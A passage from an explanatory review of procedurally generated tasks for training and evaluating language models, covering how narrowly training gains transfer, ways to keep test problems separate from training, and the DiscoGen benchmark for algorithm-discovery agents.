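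Training on Reasoning Gym's mathematics tasks also raised the Qwen model's score on MATH by 9.7 points. The same training added only 1.1 points for a Llama model, and neither model gained more than half a point on GSM8K. A larger Qwen model had gained over 20 points on MATH-500 from training with random rewards, so a similar control is needed before attributing the 9.7 points to the new problems.

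Narrow learning is easier to see in games. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained an image-capable model on one game at a time and tested it on four. The table gives average game rewards, multiplied by 100.

| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of them | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
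| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

The model trained on FrozenLake played that game almost perfectly, but it did slightly worse than before at 2048 and gained fewer than 10 points on the other two games. Testing it only on FrozenLake would not have shown how little it improved elsewhere. Training on any of the other games also helped with FrozenLake, perhaps because the model learned something basic about making moves.

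*PuzzleCraft* (2025) likewise reports that training on a single type of visual puzzle did not help with other types and sometimes hurt, whereas training on a mixture of types helped with all of them. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that spreading 20,000 training problems over four kinds of coding task, instead of using the same number from one kind, improved results on mathematics benchmarks.

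In *RLVE*, the largest test of variety, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 generators and set 50 aside. They trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the remaining generators. Accuracy on the 50 held-out generators rose with the size of the collection. A single generator can produce unlimited problems, so the benefit must have come from variety rather than quantity. However, the researchers chose the 50 at random, so some may closely resemble generators used in training.

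Training on problems with new structure can also help. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built longer problems by feeding the output of one generator's task into another. In some, the model had to work out which tasks to apply and in what order. Training on these problems raised one 14-billion-parameter model's score across a set of outside benchmarks from 48.2 to 51.3, compared with 48.8 after training on single tasks. Another rose from 58.8 to 61.1, compared with 60.1 after training on single tasks.

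Gains outside the training problems are often this small. Sileo and colleagues added problems from four generator collections to the ordinary training data of a 3-billion-parameter model, using worked examples instead of rewards. Adding Reasoning Gym problems raised the model's score on DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, from 33.1 to 39.2, but lowered its score on a set of algorithmic reasoning tasks from 43.6 to 40.7. Their own collection raised the two scores by 8.6 and 1.7 points, while the other two collections slightly lowered both. Practice on generators can therefore build broader skills, but a high score on the generator's problems is not evidence that it has.

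### Remedies and their costs

An evaluator can keep the generator private, as Srivastava and colleagues did with their MATH programs. Developers then can't train on it directly, though they can still train on similar public ones. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check it for errors. Sileo and colleagues could find the faults in Reasoning Gym only because its code is public. Testing a commercial model also means sending the questions to the company that runs it, so the evaluator has to trust the company not to train on them. Independent reviewers could inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement, which would reduce the risk of errors, but the questions could still leak through testing.

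Developers can hold whole families of problems out of training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for network control, where a fair test needs unfamiliar events such as link failures, not just new random seeds. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) went further and turned written rules into new playable games, because the usual games might have influenced the design of the algorithms it tested.

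Held-out families take a lot of work to make, and they no longer serve as a holdout once a model has trained on them. Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 generators by hand. They had tried using language models, but these often produced ambiguous questions or unreliable checkers, although current models may do better. When they wanted the best possible model, they trained on all 400 generators, which left none for testing, so they had to rely on outside benchmarks. An evaluator who doesn't control the training can't enforce a holdout.

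Generating problems larger than any the model trained on is much easier. A model that can sort 20 numbers only because it practised on lists of up to 20 may fail on 40. But the evaluator needs to know the largest size used in training, and some training programs keep raising it. Zeng and colleagues' system makes the problems harder whenever the model reaches 90% accuracy, with no upper limit. Failure on large problems also may not mean that the model lacks the method, as in the Tower of Hanoi dispute. Success is more informative, but it shows only that a practised method works at a larger size.

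### Separate training and test data in DiscoGen

A generator can also separate training from testing within every task. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that design machine learning algorithms. Its generator, DiscoGen, gives an agent some datasets to experiment on and has it write part of an algorithm. DiscoGen then tests the algorithm on other datasets, and creates the code for that test only after the agent has finished. In one task, the agent uses the environments Ant and Freeway to design a method for training game-playing programs, and DiscoGen tests the method on Pusher and Craftax.

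DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks, but that number overstates their variety. One of its 14 domains accounts for 98% of them. In the greenhouse gas domain, each of four datasets can be used for training, used for testing or left out, which gives 50 arrangements with at least one training and one test dataset. The agent has to write either or both of two parts of the algorithm, which gives 3 options. There are also 3 possible goals and 2 starting points, so the domain has 50 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 900 tasks, all drawn from the same four datasets.

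Goldie and colleagues used DiscoGen to test whether practice on more tasks produces a better agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the agent's instructions 30 times, based on the agent's results on 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The researchers compared the resulting agents using Elo ratings, a chess rating scale where higher is better.

| Tasks practised on | Familiar domains, visible datasets | Familiar domains, hidden datasets | New domains, hidden datasets |
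| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1,063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,047 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

On hidden datasets, the ratings rose with the number of tasks, even in domains not used in the revisions. They showed no clear pattern on the datasets the agents could see, so testing only on those would have missed the trend. The evidence for new domains is only suggestive, because the confidence intervals for 1 and 30 tasks overlap.

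*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that choose training data for language models. The agent sees detailed results from one set of tests, while a separate set stays hidden until the end. If the model improves only on the visible tests, the agent has fitted its choices to them.

DiscoGen hides its test datasets from the agent, but they are public, so a language model may have read about which algorithms work well on them. The list of datasets is public too, so in a domain with only four, an agent that sees two could guess that the hidden ones are among the other two. Goldie and colleagues acknowledge that some risk of contamination remains, and they plan a private version with datasets that DiscoGen doesn't include. The tests also take a lot of compute, because every candidate algorithm has to train a model before anyone can score it.
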